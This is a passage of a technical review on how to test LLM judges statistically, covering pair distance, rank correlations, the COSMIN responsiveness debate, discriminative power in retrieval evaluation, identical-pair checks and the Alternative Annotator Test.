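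The small number of pairs is another problem. MixEval-Hard, another benchmark in Xu and colleagues' table, has a τ of −1.0 for pairs less than 0.3 points apart. This means it puts every such pair in the wrong order, which is believable only if there were very few of them. For AlpacaEval, even 100 independent pairs would leave a standard error of about 0.1 on its τ of 0.196. With so little data, the small changes in τ between neighbouring margins in the table are not meaningful. Machine translation researchers have had the same problem, and *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) proposes soft pairwise accuracy, which is more stable than counting correct pairs when there are few systems or human ratings.

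But noise in the votes cannot explain all of AlpacaEval's fall. If its ranking were perfect, the Arena would have to be wrong on 40% of the pairs under 2 points apart, and Xu and colleagues' list of models makes that unlikely. Qwen2-72B and Yi-34B had AlpacaEval win rates of 29.9% and 29.7%, but they were 76 points apart on the Arena, a gap at which voters prefer the higher-scoring model about 61% of the time. GPT-4-0314 was 75 points ahead of Yi-34B on the Arena and 7.6 points behind it on AlpacaEval. The public part of the Arena data has about 4,000 votes on GPT-4-0314, enough to give a score a standard error of 5 or 6 points. So these disagreements reflect real differences between the voters' preferences and the judge's.

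### The case for distant pairs

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, take the opposite view from Xu and colleagues. In their opinion, researchers pay too much attention to close pairs and reject capable judges as a result. Their argument starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise verdicts into a ranking, which Chatbot Arena also uses. Each item has a strength θ, and item i beats item j with probability

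1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

If the strengths differ by 0.1, the stronger item should win 52.5% of the time, so a verdict for the weaker one is unsurprising. If they differ by 3, the stronger item should win 95% of the time, so a verdict for the weaker one is strong evidence that the judge made a mistake. Reversing a verdict changes its log-likelihood under the model by exactly the difference in strength. Errors on close pairs have little effect on the ranking, because they swap nearly equal items and tend to average out over many comparisons, but errors on distant pairs move an item far from its proper place.

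Brocai and Becker first tested this with simulated judges that all agreed with the human verdicts on 60% of pairs and differed only in where their errors fell. The more a judge's errors fell on distant pairs, the worse it ranked the models, so two judges with the same agreement rate can differ greatly in how well they rank.

They then had six small language models compare texts from two collections: 200 school reading passages, which teachers had ranked by how easy they are to understand, and 200 student essays with human grades. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order of the texts reversed. The proportion of pairs on which it chose the same text both times is its consistency. For each combination of judge and collection, they compared consistency with Spearman's ρ between the judge's ranking and the human one. (This is another rank correlation, which also equals 1 when the two orders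 are identical.)

Across the 12 combinations, consistency on the most distant quarter of pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy. On the closest quarter, the correlation was 0.25 and not significant. On the reading passages, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict after the swap only 22% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Whenever Gemma-3-4B changed its verdict, it had chosen the first text both times. The two judges' rankings were still about equally accurate, with ρ of 0.676 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.691 for GPT-5.4-nano.

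Gemma can rank so well because a verdict that changes with the order in which the two texts are shown counts as a tie. This cancels its position bias, so only pairs with consistent verdicts affect the ranking. Gemma was consistent on 9% of the closest pairs and 46% of the most distant ones, which was enough to put the texts in rough order but not to separate those in the middle.

The correlation of 0.25 makes the evidence for ignoring close pairs look stronger than it is. Calculated separately for each collection from the published figures, the correlation for distant pairs is high in both, at about 0.8 for the passages and almost 1 for the essays. For close pairs it is about 0 for the passages but 0.8 for the essays. With six judges in each group, these are rough estimates, but on the essays consistency on close pairs was nearly as good a guide as consistency on distant ones.

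A judge can be consistently wrong, so high consistency on distant pairs is good evidence only for judges that broadly respond to the right quality, as these six did.

Brocai and Becker claim that distant pairs expose poor judges, which is compatible with a significance test failing to expose them at a wide gap. They measure how often a judge's verdicts are consistent on distant pairs, and this rate still separated the judges, ranging from 46% to 97%. A significance test would have passed them all. Suppose nine out of ten of Gemma's consistent verdicts on distant pairs were right. At its consistency rate of 46%, Gemma would prefer the better text on about 41 of 100 such pairs and the worse one on about five, with no consistent verdict on the rest. The p-value would be far below 0.001, even though Gemma failed to reach a consistent verdict on more than half of the easiest pairs.

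### Where the virtual judges differ most

LaaJMeter's ordering experiment counts verdicts in this way. For each of their ten virtual judges, Amram and colleagues calculated the percentage of items on which the judge scored the better model's answer at least as high as the weaker model's.

| Distance | L1 (best judge) | L10 (worst judge) | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.8% | 57.2% | 7.6 |
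| 2 | 74.3% | 61.1% | 13.2 |
| 4 | 83.2% | 67.5% | 15.7 |
| 6 | 88.4% | 71.8% | 16.6 |
| 8 | 91.6% | 76.0% | 15.6 |
| 10 | 94.4% | 79.9% | 14.5 |

The judges differ most at distance 6, where the models are 3 points apart on the scale of 30. When the models are nearly equal, even the best judge can score little above 50%, partly because the better model's answer is not always the better one. When the models are very far apart, every judge approaches 100%. A normal approximation to the simulation closely reproduces these differences and predicts that the gap between the judges would shrink to about 7 percentage points at distance 20 and about 1 at distance 40.

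Counting correct verdicts separates L1 from L10 best at a much larger distance than the t-test, which works best between about 1.3 and 3.25. With this count, models that are too close are a bigger problem than models that are too far apart. At distance 10, both judges' p-values are 0.00, but their percentages of correct verdicts still differ by about three standard errors on a benchmark of 100 items. At distance 1, they differ by only about one standard error, so a single run could easily rank the two judges in the wrong order.

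However, the percentage cannot be interpreted without the distance. Amram and colleagues point out that a result of about 80% can come from L3 at distance 4 or from the much noisier L10 at distance 10. Between these two, L6 gets 79.4% at distance 6 and L7 gets 79.9% at distance 7. A team that sets a pass mark of 80% would accept or reject nearly any of these judges depending on which two models it used.

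The treatment of ties can matter even more with real judges, because they often give whole numbers, while the virtual judges' scores have decimals and almost never tie. If equal scores count in the judge's favour, a judge that gives every answer a 7 gets 100%. Fandina and colleagues avoided this in their own ordering tests by counting ties as failures.

### Matching the gap to the judge's job

Brocai and Becker are right about a judge that has to rank models of widely varying ability, such as one used to find the few promising models among forty. Mistakes between models of similar ability hardly matter there, but putting a weak model near the top is a serious error. A tester should therefore count how many distant pairs the judge gets wrong. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to become more important as judges improve and leaderboards include more models of nearly equal ability.

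A developer choosing between two versions of a model needs a judge that ranks close pairs correctly. A τ of 0.87 over a whole leaderboard is almost no help in deciding whether to trust a 2-point gain. With the error of 4 points that roughly fits AlpacaEval, a version that scores 2 points higher has a 69% probability of really being better. The probability rises to 89% with a lead of 5 points and 95% with a lead of 6.6. These figures assume that real differences of all sizes are equally common. If most changes to a model make little difference, the probabilities are lower.

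Even Xu and colleagues' close pairs don't fully match this use. They motivate their study with models that share a base and differ only in training, but many of their close pairs come from different companies, like Qwen2-72B and Yi-34B. Such models may have equal scores because the judge's preference for one model's style offsets the other's higher quality. Two versions of one model usually share more of their style, so more of the judge's bias cancels, and the judge may order them more reliably than a τ of 0.196 implies. This advantage disappears if the new version was trained to write differently.

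Testing a judge on realistic pairs of similar models takes more human work than testing it on distant ones, because people also need many comparisons to tell which of two similar models is better. Deutsch and colleagues therefore suggest focusing human effort on direct comparisons between similar systems instead of ratings spread over a diverse field. They also ask anyone who proposes a new evaluation measure to report its correlation with human rankings at several score differences, so that users can look up the correlation for an improvement of the size they found.

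## Can the test compare judges if the gap is held fixed?

A tester choosing between two judges can have both score the same answers from the same two models. The gap is then the same for both judges, so its size can't favour either. If one judge's scores give a t of 10 and the other's give a t of 4, the first would seem to be the better judge. Medical researchers argued over the same inference in 2010 and 2011, when deciding how to compare health questionnaires.

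### The dispute over health questionnaires

Patients often fill in a questionnaire about pain or disability before and after a treatment. If the treatment works, the scores on a good questionnaire should reflect the change. Researchers call this ability to detect change responsiveness. Some measured it with a paired t-test on the before and after scores, and others with an effect size, the mean change divided by a standard deviation. The questionnaire corresponds to the judge, the patients to the test items, the two occasions to the two models, and the effect of the treatment to the gap between the models.

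*The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies* (Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues, 2010) explains the decisions of the COSMIN panel, a group of 43 experts that set standards for studies of such questionnaires. The panel rejected the paired t-test as a measure of responsiveness because the test measures significant change instead of valid change, and because its result depends on the number of patients. The panel also rejected effect sizes and the squared ratio of two questionnaires' t-statistics because, in its view, these measure how much the treatment changed the patients, not how good the questionnaire is.

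The panel gave similar advice about known groups. For example, people who are off work with low back pain should report more disability than people with back pain who are still working. A significant difference between the groups is little evidence of the questionnaire's quality, because significance depends on how many people take part. The panel wanted researchers to state in advance how large a difference they expected, then check whether the groups' scores differed by that much.

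Angst (2011), in *The new COSMIN guidelines confront traditional concepts of responsiveness*, objected that researchers compare two questionnaires by giving both to the same patients at the same times. The treatment is therefore the same for both, and any difference between the effect sizes must come from the questionnaires. Angst compares this to choosing the sharper of two cameras, which doesn't require knowing what the objects in the picture are like. In algebraic terms, if the two questionnaires report changes of a and b, and the true change is c, the difference between their errors is (a − c) − (b − c) = a − b, which doesn't depend on c.

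Angst also had practical objections. The panel wanted researchers to compare changes in questionnaire scores with an external standard, but none exists for pain. The panel's alternative was to test a list of hypotheses about how the changes should correlate with other measures. Angst considered such lists arbitrary. In one study by the panel's organisers, the data refuted six of eight hypotheses about mobility, which counted as poor responsiveness, but the result might have been different with other hypotheses.

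The algebra is correct, but a − b only measures how far apart the questionnaires are, and a researcher wants to know which is closer to c. If they show changes of 8 and 4 points, the first is right if the true change is 8, and the second is right if it is 4. The camera comparison has the same weakness, since a camera can make a picture look sharper by exaggerating the edges.

In a reply printed with Angst's article, the panel's organisers argued that one cannot tell from a single effect size both how well the treatment worked and how good the questionnaire is. An effect size of zero, for instance, can mean that the treatment failed or that the questionnaire missed its effect. They imagined three questionnaires with effect sizes of 0.8, 0.40 and 0.15, used with a treatment that researchers expect to have a moderate effect. The second questionnaire appears best. The first seems to overestimate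 the effect, perhaps because it shows change in patients who have not changed, and the third seems to underestimate it.

They conceded that comparing questionnaires in one study can be evidence of which is more responsive, as long as the researchers state beforehand how large an effect they expect. They still counted older studies that relied on effect sizes alone as evidence, but weaker evidence than people had thought.

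Who is right depends on the kind of error. Random noise adds scatter but doesn't affect the mean change, so it can only lower an effect size. If the three questionnaires differed only in noise, the one with the largest effect size would be the least noisy, and Angst's inference would hold. The first questionnaire can overestimate the effect only if it has some other error, such as patients reporting an improvement to please their doctor. The effect sizes of 0.8, 0.40 and 0.15 are consistent with both explanations, and the only reason to suspect that 0.8 is too high is that the researchers expected a moderate effect.

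### The squared ratio of t-statistics

For LLM judges that differ only in noise, the ratio the panel rejected works as Angst would expect. The expected t is √n times the gap, divided by the standard deviation of the score differences, where n is the number of items. Two judges that score the same outputs have the same n and the same gap, so both cancel when one t is divided by the other, and the squared ratio equals the ratio of the two variances. For the example judges with noise of 1 and 5 points, it is 51/3 = 17 at every gap, so the poor judge needs 17 times as many items to match the good one.

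The ratio also lets a tester compare a judge that uses a seven-point scale with one that scores from 0 to 30, because multiplying all of a judge's scores by a constant leaves t unchanged.

In a single run, however, the observed squared ratio varies around 17, by an amount that depends on the gap. At a gap of 0.5 with 100 items, the poor judge's t averages 0.7, typically varies by about one either way, and falls below zero in about one run in four, so the ratio can take almost any value. At a gap of 3, the poor judge's t averages 4.2, and the squared ratio lies between about 10 and 29 in two runs out of three. A wide gap therefore makes the comparison of t-statistics more precise, although it makes the significance verdicts useless.

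Squaring also removes the sign, so the tester has to check separately that each judge prefers the better model.

Each row of Amram and colleagues' p-value table holds the gap fixed, which is why the first row puts the ten virtual judges in almost the right order. In their simulation, the squared ratio for the best judge, L1, and the worst, L10, depends on the gap because the differences between items spread out as the models move apart. The table gives this ratio at three distances, along with a normal approximation of how often the better of two judges would get the higher t in a single run with 100 items.

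| Distance | Squared ratio, L1 to L10 | L1 gets a higher t than L10 | L5 gets a higher t than L6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | 5.3 | 98% | 57% |
| 10 | 3.6 | over 99.9% | 65% |

Although the ratio shrinks, L1 beats L10 more reliably at large distances, because both t-statistics grow much more than their random variation does. At distance 10, every judge's p-value rounds to 0.00, but a tester who looked at the t-statistics would almost never confuse the best judge with the worst. Neighbouring judges such as L5 and L6 remain hard to tell apart at any distance.

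The noise in L10's score differences has almost seven times the variance of the noise in L1's. But for real models, with the spread estimated from the experts' marks on COBOL explanations, the squared ratio for L1 and L10 would be only about 1.7. A ratio close to 1 can therefore mean either that the judges are equally good or that the models differ so unevenly that the judges' noise hardly affects the ratio.

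### When the larger t comes from bias

A differential bias adds to or subtracts from the gap in a judge's scores, so the gap no longer cancels in the ratio. The table applies this to the two example judges, with 100 items.

| Judge | Expected t at a gap of 0.5 | Expected t at a gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise 1 | 2.9 | 17.3 |
| Noise 5 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Noise 5, adds 2 points to the better model | 3.5 | 7.0 |
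| Noise 1, adds 0.4 points to the weaker model | 0.6 | 15.0 |

When the true gap is half a point, the noisy judge with a 2-point bias gets a higher t than the accurate judge. Its scores show a gap of 2.5 points, five times the true one, so it corresponds to the first questionnaire in the organisers' example. The fourth judge gets the lowest t, even though it has little noise and a small bias.

At a gap of 3, the low-noise judges are well ahead again, because biases of this size are small compared with the gap. This supports comparing judges on distant models only if the bias stays the same, and distant models also tend to differ more in style, which could increase the bias. If the noisy judge's bias grew in proportion to the gap, reaching 12 points at a gap of 3, that judge would keep its lead.

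In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, the LLM judge's gap between refined and raw code on overall usefulness was 2.8 times the human rater's. The judge gave the refined code 4.75 out of 5, and the human gave it 4.25. The judge gave the raw code 1.30, and the human gave it 3.00, so most of the difference between their gaps comes from the judge's lower score for the raw code. The judge's gap was also larger on naming, structure and comments.

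Anyone who ranked the two by the size of the gap would prefer the judge to the human. That ranking could be correct, since the human had no experience of reverse engineering and, when given four of the pairs again, repeated the exact mark only a quarter of the time. Checking it would require knowing how much better the refined code really is. The COSMIN panel asks for an expected size for such a difference, but a tester without labels does not have one.

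### Discriminative power

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, have compared instruments at fixed gaps for years. People or an LLM judge label the documents that many search systems retrieve, as in the evaluation that Clarke and Dietz examined, and the labels determine each system's score on each query. Researchers can compare two sets of labels by their discriminative power, also called sensitivity, which is the share of all system pairs whose scores differ significantly. Both sets of labels apply to the same systems, so the gaps are the same for both.

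Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* with GPT-3.5, a model now long outdated. They took 63 entries from a 2021 evaluation, or 1,953 pairs, and had GPT-3.5 relabel the passages that human assessors had already labelled. When entries were scored by mean average precision, paired t-tests found a significant difference in 72% of the pairs with the human labels and 65% with GPT-3.5's. With NDCG@10, which looks at the first ten results, the figures were 74% and 69%. The researchers did not correct for running so many tests, so some of the significant differences may be due to chance.

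The two sets of labels separated similar shares of pairs but differed a great deal. On a binary scale, GPT-3.5 labeled 58% of the passages that the assessors had judged relevant as not relevant. Chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.26, compared with 0.52 in a similar earlier experiment with two sets of human labels.

Discriminative power is a pass rate averaged over many pairs of models, so it depends on how far apart the models are. With 100 items and a two-sided test, if the gaps between models are spread evenly from 0 to 3 points, the good judge in our example separates 88% of the pairs and the poor one 53%. If the gaps are spread evenly from 0 to 10 points, the figures are 97% and 86%. Adding some very weak models to the comparison would therefore make the two judges look more alike. Holding the gaps fixed makes the comparison fair, but a good judge and a poor one can still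 get similar pass rates.

If gaps are evenly spread, as assumed above, the share of pairs that a test fails to separate is proportional to the standard error. In Faggioli and colleagues' results, the test failed to separate 28% of pairs with human labels and 35% with GPT-3.5's labels, so the standard error was about 1.25 times as large with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 would have needed about 1.6 times as many queries to match the human labels. This holds only if GPT-3.5's labels differed from the human ones in noise alone, which we cannot tell from the percentages.

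### Counting true and false significant results

Two sets of labels can yield the same number of significant differences between systems, but for different pairs. *Measuring Hypothesis Testing Errors in the Evaluation of Retrieval Systems* (McKechnie, McDonald and Macdonald, 2025) gives an example. With the alternative labels, the test found ten differences that were not significant with the human labels and missed ten others that were, so the difference in discriminative power was zero.

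Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, first released in November 2024, therefore took the human labels as the truth and counted errors. They used five years of a public search evaluation, in which people had labelled the results for some queries and GPT-4 had labelled those for others. For every pair of systems, they ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test once with each set of labels. A true positive is a pair that differs significantly under both, and a false positive is one that differs significantly only under GPT-4's labels. (Direction does not enter into these definitions, so a pair would count as a true positive even if the two sets of labels favoured different systems.)

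The first two columns of figures use all the queries, and the last two use random subsets of GPT-4's queries, each with as many queries as the humans labelled. The scores are NDCG. True positives are percentages of the pairs that differ significantly under the human labels, and false positives are percentages of the remaining pairs.

| Year | True positives, all queries | False positives, all queries | True positives, equal numbers | False positives, equal numbers |
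|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 92% | 67% | 83% | 42% |
| 2020 | 98% | 54% | 94% | 37% |
| 2021 | 98% | 72% | 91% | 36% |
| 2022 | 97% | 74% | 92% | 45% |
| 2023 | 98% | 94% | 93% | 67% |

Otero and colleagues call the false-positive rate "exceedingly high" and conclude that LLM labels do not preserve the significant differences found with human labels. Comparing discriminative power alone would have led to nearly the opposite conclusion, because GPT-4's labels, with more queries, separated more pairs than the human labels did.

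But many of these false positives would have occurred even if GPT-4's labels had been as good as the human ones. In 2021, people labelled 53 queries and GPT-4 labelled 424. A test with eight times as many queries can detect smaller differences, and most pairs of systems differ at least slightly. If the gaps are evenly spread, about 67% of the pairs that fail to reach significance on 53 queries should reach it on 424 other queries with labels of the same quality, compared with the 72% that Otero and colleagues found.

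They suspected this, which is why they equalised the numbers. But the queries still differed, and a new set of queries favours different systems by chance. On the same assumption, about 28% of the pairs that are not significant on one set should be significant on another of equal size. If many gaps are close to zero, the expected share is lower. The observed rates of 36% to 67% suggest that GPT-4's labels do separate pairs that human labels would not, but the excess over the expected share is much smaller than the percentages alone imply. The reason for the excess is also unclear. GPT-4 may have been biased towards some systems, or it may have been less noisy than the assessors and found real differences that they missed.

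The nearest thing to a replication is by McKechnie and colleagues, who found the reverse. They had Llama 3 label results from the 2019 and 2020 evaluations. Its labels produced no false positives in 2019 and three in 2020, but about half of the significant differences disappeared in each year.

The conflicting results probably have more to do with the study designs than with the two LLMs. McKechnie and colleagues compared labels for the same queries, so chance variation in the choice of queries affected both sets alike. They also corrected for the number of tests, which sets a stricter threshold for each pair. Otero and colleagues did not, and the Wilcoxon test they used may have added a few false positives, since *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (2019) found it more prone to them than the t-test in simulations of retrieval systems. That study also set the true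 distance between two systems and plotted power against it, much as LaaJMeter later did for judges.

McKechnie and colleagues also included a deliberately crude labelling method, which marks the documents retrieved by the most systems as relevant without looking at their content. They scored each method by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on significant and non-significant pairs. On the 2020 data, the crude method scored 0.726 and Llama 3 scored 0.727, but Kendall's τ with the human ranking was 0.53 for the crude method and 0.86 for Llama 3. Balanced accuracy depends only on whether a difference is significant, not on which system it favours. The crude method did no better than chance on the 2019 data, so its success in 2020 may have been a fluke, but it shows that labels made without reading the documents can reproduce many significance verdicts.

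### Discriminative power among current judges

The same count can be repeated with recent models, using the five judges Han and Kim tested and the 23 pairs of systems where the human votes were significant.

| Judge | Pairs with a significant result | Of these, same direction as the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19 | 17 |
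| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 7 |

In this case, a tester without the votes could have ranked the five judges correctly by discriminative power, that is, by counting each judge's significant results, because the judges that separated more pairs also agreed with the voters more often. The count would still have made Luna look better than it was, because it includes Luna's seven significant mistakes as well as its correct results.

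Bias may also explain part of the lead held by the top two judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite. The voters ranked systems from Google and OpenAI in the top four places and systems from Anthropic in the bottom three. On a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the two judges scored Google's and OpenAI's systems 0.10 to 0.16 higher than the voters did, and Anthropic's about 0.11 lower. This exaggerated the differences the voters had found, and wider gaps reach significance more easily.

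Alternatively, the votes may have made the gaps look too small. Careless voters pull every win rate towards 50%, so a judge with less random error would show wider gaps even if it were unbiased. Angst would presumably favour this explanation, and the COSMIN panel would ask how large the gaps should be. We cannot determine that from the votes, because their accuracy is in doubt.

Opus and Sonnet both favoured Anthropic's systems more than the voters did. They ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth of the nine systems, while the voters ranked it seventh. This preference narrowed several of the gaps that the voters saw, which reduced the two judges' discriminative power. If the voters had ranked Anthropic's systems first, the same preference would have widened the gaps and given Opus and Sonnet more significant results.

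### RECOM: separating models by length

*RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares evaluation metrics on two properties that researchers often treat as one. The first, which the paper calls validity, is whether a metric can distinguish a real answer from an irrelevant one. The second, which it calls discriminative power, is whether a metric can distinguish one model from another, although the paper measures this by effect size instead of by counting significant pairs.

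They had five small open models answer 11,528 open-ended questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit. Each metric scored the answers by comparing them with the replies people had posted. To measure validity, they also scored every answer against the replies to a different question. They expressed validity and discriminative power as an effect size, Cohen's d, and for discriminative power they used the largest d between any two models.

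| Metric | Validity | Discriminative power | Discriminative power after controlling for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | about 2 | below 0.1 | not reported |
| BERTScore precision | about 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| MoverScore | modest | 0.37 | 0.34 |

Cosine similarity compares the overall meaning of two texts, while BERTScore and MoverScore compare them word by word. No metric scored high on both properties. By discriminative power alone, BERTScore precision would be by far the best metric. The squared ratio of its d to cosine similarity's is about 40, so separating the models equally well with cosine similarity would seem to take at least 40 times as many questions.

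Most of that advantage came from length. The models' answers averaged between 12 and 33 words, and BERTScore precision ranked the models almost exactly from the shortest answers to the longest. When the team removed the part of the score that length could predict, the metric's largest effect fell from 0.63 to 0.09. This correction may go too far, because it also removes any real difference in quality that correlates with length. Even so, there is no sign that the metric separated the models by anything else.

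Krishnappa and colleagues also tested three LLM judges on 1,000 of the questions, asking them to rate how relevant each answer was and how well it reflected the human replies. All three easily told real answers from mismatched ones, with d between 2.0 and 3.5. This is a known-groups test with a very large gap, so only a very poor judge would fail it. The team describes passing as necessary but not sufficient, because it shows that a judge reacts to the topic but does not show whether it can recognise a good answer.

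The judges' largest effects between models were only 0.10 to 0.16 for how well the answers reflected the replies. Even an effect of 0.10 would be significant with 1,000 questions, since it gives a t of 3.2. For relevance, the largest effects were 0.40 to 0.57, and the judges favoured the models with longer answers, whereas BERTScore precision had favoured those with shorter ones. The judges and BERTScore precision thus produced sizeable effects in opposite directions on the same outputs, and choosing the one with the larger effect would not show which ranking was right.

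The team sees a trade-off in these results, with metrics that are good at recognising relevant answers tending to be bad at separating models. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about length. BERTScore precision has lower validity than cosine similarity, yet after the correction it separates the models no better. MoverScore keeps a moderate effect, but one metric is hardly enough to establish a trade-off.

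The five models may also be close in quality. Krishnappa and colleagues had no independent ranking of them, so a small effect can mean either that the metric is insensitive or that the models are nearly equal. The COSMIN panel's organisers described the same ambiguity for a treatment with no measurable effect. Krishnappa's team says researchers would need models with a known and larger gap in quality to resolve it.

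## What shows a judge's quality better than a significant difference?

A tester can measure a judge's quality without a significance test. The available methods depend on whether the tester has no labels, pairs of answers constructed so that one is better, or labels from people.

### Without labels: Kendall's τ between two models' scores

Besides the t-test, Amram and colleagues tried another measure that needs no labels. The judge scores two models' answers to the same 100 items, and Kendall's τ measures how similarly the two lists of scores order the items, not the models. Some items are hard for every model, so an accurate judge should put the items in much the same order for both models. Random errors make the two orders less alike and lower τ.

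| Distance | L1 (best judge) | L3 | L5 | L10 (worst judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.45 |

The measure τ separates the virtual judges at every distance, including distance 10, where all their p-values round to 0.00. Distance has little effect on τ because adding the same amount to all of one model's scores doesn't change the order of the items. τ falls slowly with distance only because each step between virtual models moves some items up and others down, which changes the true order too.

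The team's results don't quite support its suggestion that a τ of about 0.70 is enough to tell good judges from poor ones, even when the tester has only a rough idea of the distance. L1 falls below 0.70 at distances 9 and 10, while L3, which has trouble with three times as many items, passes at distance 1.

The threshold also depends on how much the items vary in difficulty. The published values for L1 and L10 are roughly what a normal approximation gives if the items' true scores have a standard deviation of 6 points. If the standard deviation were 3 points, the same judges would have a τ at distance 1 of about 0.61 for L1 and 0.26 for L10. The best judge would fail the threshold on this more uniform benchmark without making any more errors.

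Real models may differ too much for the threshold to work. The experts' marks on COBOL explanations suggest that the difference between two real models can vary by 6.8 points from item to item on a 30-point scale. If each model's true scores vary by 6 points, the two models' scores have a correlation of only 0.36, and even a perfect judge would have a τ of about 0.23. If half the variance in the difference came from inconsistent experts, a perfect judge would reach about 0.48, which is L10's value in the simulation.

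A more basic problem is that a judge can get a high τ without judging the answers well. A judge that scored only the question would give both models identical scores, and its τ would be 1. Any item-dependent bias that affects both models' scores also raises τ. Nor does τ reflect which model is better, so a judge could deduct five points from every answer by the better model without changing τ.

The t-test would detect the judge that ignores the answers, because its mean difference is zero, so using both measures is better than using either alone. But a judge that scored the question and added half a point for the longer answer would pass both whenever the better model wrote longer answers.

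### With constructed pairs: the smallest gap a judge can detect

A tester who can build answers of known quality can measure how large a quality gap a judge needs to pick the better answer reliably. Usami and colleagues did this with their series of answers, each of which meets one more requirement than the last. They found the smallest gap at which a judge picks the better answer at least 75% of the time. This gap was one requirement for both Qwen judges and larger for Llama-3.1-8B. Testers can compare it directly with the gaps they expect between answers when the judge is in use.

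If the team measured only how often a judge finds the better answer, a judge that always names a winner would have an advantage. The team therefore added pairs of identical answers, for which a tie is the only right verdict. They call a preference between identical answers "dark current", after the current that flows in a light sensor when no light reaches it.

A judge's false-preference rate can depend on the kind of identical pairs it is given. In an exploratory study, Llama-3.1-8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts but named a winner on all 80 pairs of empty or blank ones. The pooled false-preference rate of 67% comes entirely from the empty or blank pairs, so it is misleading about how the judge handles other input.

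The protocol has two main pass criteria, each based on a one-sided 95% confidence bound:

- The rate of preferences between identical answers must be below 5%, even at the upper bound.
- The rate of choosing the better answer must be at least 75%, even at the lower bound. Ties and unreadable verdicts count as misses.

For the main study, Usami and colleagues took 102 fresh items from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark in which one answer to each question is marked as better. They paired each better answer once with an exact copy of itself and once with a worse answer of similar length. Two judges assessed the pairs under a neutral prompt and a strict one.

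| Judge | Prompt | False preferences, identical pairs | Better answer chosen | Lower bound | Ties | Wrong answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 82% | 78% | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 59% | 54% | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 87% | 83% | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 79% | 74.5% | 14 | 28 |

Both judges passed the identical-pair check under both prompts. With no false preferences in 102 pairs, the upper bound on the false-preference rate is 2.9%, because a judge with that true rate would still call all 102 pairs ties 5% of the time. But both judges missed the accuracy criterion under the strict prompt, Qwen3.6 by half a percentage point.

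The two misses have different causes. When Qwen2.5 named a winner, it was right 88% of the time under the strict prompt and 83% under the neutral one. It had become more cautious about naming a winner, and whether that is a fault depends on how much harm a tie does. Qwen3.6 became slightly less accurate even when it named a winner, falling from 89% under the neutral prompt to 85% under the strict one.

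The reverse happened with gpt-oss-120b on the same 102 items. Under the neutral prompt, it chose the better answer 89% of the time but preferred one of two identical answers twice. Two errors in 102 give an upper bound of 6% on the error rate, so the judge failed the identical-pair criterion. Its true rate may still be below 5%, but only more pairs could show whether it is.

Passing the identical-pair check proves little. Llama-3.1-8B tied on every identical pair of ordinary texts, yet it almost always favoured the same position when two equally good answers differed in wording. A tester who wants to catch invented preferences also needs differently worded pairs, which are harder to construct because someone has to establish that the answers are equally good.

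For program code, a computer can check whether two solutions are equivalent. Usami and colleagues generated 96 small programming tasks, each with a reference solution, an equivalent solution written differently and a faulty one. They ran every solution on every permitted input, nearly 52,000 in all, to confirm which solutions behaved alike. Three judges, Qwen3.8, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super, called a tie on all the equivalent pairs and passed both criteria under both prompts. The tasks came from eight simple templates, so real programs would be a harder test, but the method needs no expert and so suits projects that have trouble finding one.

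The accuracy criterion still depends on the gap between the answers when that gap hasn't been measured. RewardBench 2 shows which answer in each pair is better but not by how much, so the 75% pass mark applies only to its particular mixture of easy and hard pairs. An average can also hide a weak area. On a further 485 items, Qwen3.5-35B passed both criteria under both prompts, but with the strict prompt it chose the better answer in only 38% of its verdicts on questions about following precise instructions.

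### With several annotators: can the judge stand in for one?

Human marks allow a hypothesis test that is about the judge. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, test whether an LLM's marks are a fair substitute for those of a human annotator. The steps are these:

1. At least three people mark a sample of items, typically 50 to 100, and the judge marks the same items.
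2. The tester sets one person aside. On each item, the tester measures how close that person's mark is to the marks of the remaining people, and how close the judge's mark is.
3. The tester calculates ρ_f, the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the person, and ρ_h, the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge. Equally close marks count towards both.
4. A paired t-test tests the null hypothesis ρ_f ≤ ρ_h − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper.
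5. The tester repeats this for every person and corrects the p-values for the number of tests. The judge passes if it leads to a rejection for at least half of the people.

The recommended ε is 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. This choice can determine whether a judge passes. Suppose that on 100 items the judge is closer to the other annotators on 10, the person is closer on 18, and the two are equally close on 72. Then ρ_f is 0.82 and ρ_h is 0.90. With an ε of 0.2, p is 0.012 before correction, and the judge would pass if comparing it with each of the other annotators gave the same result. With an ε of 0.1, p is 0.35 and it would fail.

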